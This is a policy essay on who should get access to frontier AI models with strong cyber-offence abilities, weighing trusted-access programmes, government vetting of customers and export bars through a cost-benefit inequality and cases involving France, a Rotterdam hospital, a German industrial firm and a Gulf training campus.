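Access has also become a diplomatic matter for private companies. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* cites a report that three Japanese banks got Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. Banks without such help have reason to look elsewhere, and the French developer Mistral was reportedly in talks with European banks about a similar model. In April, before the June order, Reuters reported that Britain had already said it would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France,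 Germany and Canada.

### Who chooses the customers

Someone has to decide who gets access to any trusted-access programme, and in Glasswing the company does. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools, which gives them power over competition in the security industry. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Politico he found it deeply concerning that companies, rather than regulators, were making such decisions.

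*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent government officials the names of customers for clearance during the staggered release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. For Mythos 5, Commerce approved a list of more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

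Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI's public statement also opposed making such a process the "long-term default". But Altman called government testing good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", according to Fortune (2026).

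The review was quick, since OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after the limited release. It is harder to call the review understandable, because the White House does not plan to publish the voluntary framework it has since developed, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Outsiders also cannot check whether the review was fair. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Other critics told Roytburg and Nolan that a system without published criteria or appeals lets officials favour some companies over others.

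OpenAI has a financial interest in objecting, because it earns money from every customer it admits. It also picks its own testers for Astra's strongest cyber abilities. But Altman is right that officials should not approve customers one at a time in private, because a rejected company cannot learn what it did wrong or whether a competitor had better connections. The government does have one advantage over a developer, since its intelligence agencies may know that a respectable-looking customer is a front.

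A better arrangement would use that knowledge without letting officials decide the whole list. The government would publish the conditions for entry, and the developer would admit anyone who met them. Officials could veto a named customer but would have to give their reasons to an independent reviewer with a security clearance. RUSI asks of any system of tiers who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse an excluded organisation has. It contrasts the classified American threshold with the European Union's AI Act, whose published text lets the AI Office demand information about models and evaluate them.

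### Weighing a delay against its cost

A simple inequality can test the fourth premise. Let Δp be the amount by which a bar lowers the chance of a successful attack in each month that the adversary lacks the model, and H the harm such an attack would do. T is the number of months by which the bar delays the adversary, c is the monthly cost of the bar, and D is how many months it lasts. The bar is worth its cost if:

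Δp × H × T > c × D

D is usually longer than T, because the adversary may steal the model or find an equal one before officials lift the bar.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a bar makes the adversary wait six months and, during that time, cuts the chance of a major cyberattack from 1.5 to 1 per cent a month. If the attack would do $50 billion of damage, the benefit is 0.005 × $50 billion × 6, or $1.5 billion. Suppose also that the bar lasts nine months and costs $100 million a month in lost sales, weaker cooperation with allies and flaws that foreign defenders fail to find. The total cost is then $900 million, and the net benefit is $600 million.

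The table changes one input at a time between a low and a high guess.

| Input | Low and high guess | Net benefit at low guess | Net benefit at high guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fall in attack probability (Δp) | 0.05 to 2 percentage points | −$750m | +$5,100m |
| Harm from an attack (H) | $20bn to $100bn | −$300m | +$2,100m |
| Delay (T) | 3 to 9 months | −$150m | +$1,350m |
| Monthly cost (c) | $50m to $300m | +$1,050m | −$1,200m |
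| Duration (D) | 6 to 18 months | +$900m | −$300m |

Any of the five quantities can reverse the result, but the fall in attack probability (Δp) matters most. Its high guess is 40 times its low one, while no other range exceeds a factor of six. The range is wide because Δp depends on how much the model helps, what else the adversary can use and whether the bar holds, so it combines the uncertainty in the first three premises. In the example, the bar breaks even if it lowers the attack probability by 0.3 percentage points a month, and nobody could measure an attack probability that precisely.

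Officials can do little about that uncertainty, but they can lower the cost by narrowing the bar. A bar that applied only to a small set of hostile users and cost $10 million a month would break even at 0.03 percentage points, which is below even the low guess. A narrow bar can therefore be worthwhile when a broad one may not be, as long as the hostile users do not evade it by posing as someone else.

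A bar can also make attacks more likely. If it denies the model to defenders who would have used it to repair flaws, and the adversary has other tools that can exploit those flaws, Δp may be negative. If it is, a larger estimate of the harm strengthens the case against the bar. An official who calls for a broad restriction because a cyberattack would be catastrophic first has to rule out that the restriction would make one more likely.

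The fifth premise requires more than passing this test. Suppose trusted access would achieve 80 per cent of the bar's benefit at 20 per cent of its cost. Its net benefit would be $1.02 billion ($1.2 billion minus $180 million), compared with $600 million for the bar. Moving from trusted access to a full bar would add $300 million of benefit and $720 million of cost, so trusted access is the better choice even though the bar is better than doing nothing.

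### Weights for an ally's data centre

Suppose the French government asks for the weights of a model like Mythos 5, to run in its own data centre so that the US government can never cut off its access. People in Washington would worry that someone might steal the weights from France or that a later French government might share them, though few would fear a French attack. A thief would gain a great deal as long as no open-weight model was comparable. A restriction would be effective because the export requires the developer to hand over the weights, which it can refuse to do.

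Hosted access is a milder measure, but it does not meet France's need to be independent of the provider. France may also reasonably think that the United States should trust an ally with software when it already shares far more sensitive things with some of its allies.

A temporary bar is justified here, until independent inspectors confirm that the French site could withstand a leading state's hackers. After that, the United States could license the transfer on condition that France reports breaches and passes the weights to nobody else. If the site never reaches that level, France could still have the weights once a comparable model is public, because a thief would then gain little from them. France would get a model some months old that nobody can withdraw. That is probably enough for running public services, but it would not be enough for a French agency that needs to find flaws before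 attackers do.

### Hosted access for an allied hospital

Suppose a hospital in Rotterdam uses a public model to summarise patients' records and draft letters. The argument for a bar fails at the first premise, because a model with working safeguards does not help the hospital build a weapon. Someone could steal a doctor's password and try to jailbreak the model, but they could also open their own account. Identity checks and monitoring address that risk with far less harm than a bar that interrupts care.

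The hospital's security team is a harder case. It may want Mythos 5.2 to look for flaws in the software that runs the hospital's scanners and infusion pumps, and here the first premise holds. Glasswing includes healthcare organisations, but one hospital does not affect 100 million people. The team could apply for Defense Access, though it might have to settle how long Anthropic keeps its data. Anthropic is preparing a system that stores prompts and answers on the customer's own infrastructure, which may suit a hospital better than having Anthropic store them for 30 days.

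### A model that foreign defenders need

A German company that makes control systems for power stations is a clearer candidate for trusted access. The model it wants could do serious damage in the wrong hands, and for now no open-weight model can match it on the hardest exploits. If officials considered only these two facts, they would deny the company access.

The bar is unjustified because it would do too much harm and a milder measure exists. American power stations may run the same German control systems, so a flaw that the German engineers miss leaves American customers exposed too. Instead of a bar, Anthropic could vet the company as it vets American ones, limit access to named staff and keep records of their requests.

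Vetting could miss a spy at the German company, but Glasswing accepts the same risk with American companies. If officials think foreign companies are more exposed to spying, they can require stricter checks for them. They should also set a deadline for each decision, because defenders who wait three months, as ENISA did, may get the model only shortly before attackers get something similar.

### Frontier training at a Gulf campus

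The argument for a bar is strongest when an American developer wants to train its next frontier model in Abu Dhabi. Nobody can test the model before it exists, so officials have to judge it by its predecessor. If the developer's last model could find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems, officials should assume the next one will too. Rivals could not download an equivalent model on the day training ended, and no security measure fully protects the weights against the host government.

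BIS can also enforce this bar more easily than most, through the conditions on chip licences. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for advanced chips bound for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, though preapproved companies may be exempt. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are both in D:4.

The bar is less of a burden than it looks, because the developer could still use the campus to serve models that have passed their tests at home. It would need to find chips and electricity for the training run elsewhere, which could delay the model by months if American sites were full. Emirati officials might also feel that the US government had misled them about the purpose of the campus. But the bar need only cover runs likely to produce a model with serious weapons capability, so the developer could still train weaker models there. BIS could lift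 the condition if outside inspectors found a way to secure the site against its host.

If an Emirati company trains its own model on the same campus, the United States instead has to decide whether to trust the company and the Emirati government with what the model can do.

### Where advocates of denial and of wide exports part ways

Both groups would serve the hospital and refuse a hostile intelligence service. When BIS announced the November rule, it likewise committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" while keeping sensitive technology from people who would use it against the United States. Almost everyone can agree with these aims, because they leave open how to treat customers who are neither hostile nor fully trusted.

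Advocates of wide exports argue that a Gulf campus full of American chips and models is a customer China did not get, and that restrictions on training give the host country a reason to look for other partners. Advocates of denial reply that the United States can win back a lost customer but cannot recover stolen weights. That reply is convincing for the newest frontier models, but it does not justify restricting the chips and models that a Gulf company uses for translation or oil exploration.

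They also disagree about how much misuse to accept. Altman argued in an interview that society should tolerate some hacking and fraud in return for broad access to AI, and that leaving advanced AI to a single laboratory would be an unacceptable trade-off (reported in Khaama Press, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says AI Benefits Justify Accepting Some Risks*). Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, contrasts Altman's view of a race between democracies and authoritarian states with Anthropic's call for tighter controls on chips. OpenAI also signed the summer's industry letter against restricting open-weight models. Anthropic was the only major frontier laboratory that neither signed nor publicly supported the letter (News Anyway, *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant*, 2026).

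Altman's trade makes sense for fraud, which banks and police can limit and learn from. It makes much less sense for a pathogen, because one successful attack could kill thousands of people. But advocates of denial should take his point about concentration seriously. If only a few hundred organisations can use the strongest tools, they gain an advantage over every competitor, hospital and small country outside the group. A monthly cost in dollars doesn't include that advantage, which grows the longer a restriction lasts.

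The two groups would disagree most about the French request for weights. Advocates of wide exports would worry that France will build on Qwen if it is refused, while advocates of denial would worry that someone could steal the weights from one more site. Inspecting the site would address much of the concern about theft. It would do less to keep France from turning to Qwen, because France may not wait for the inspectors.
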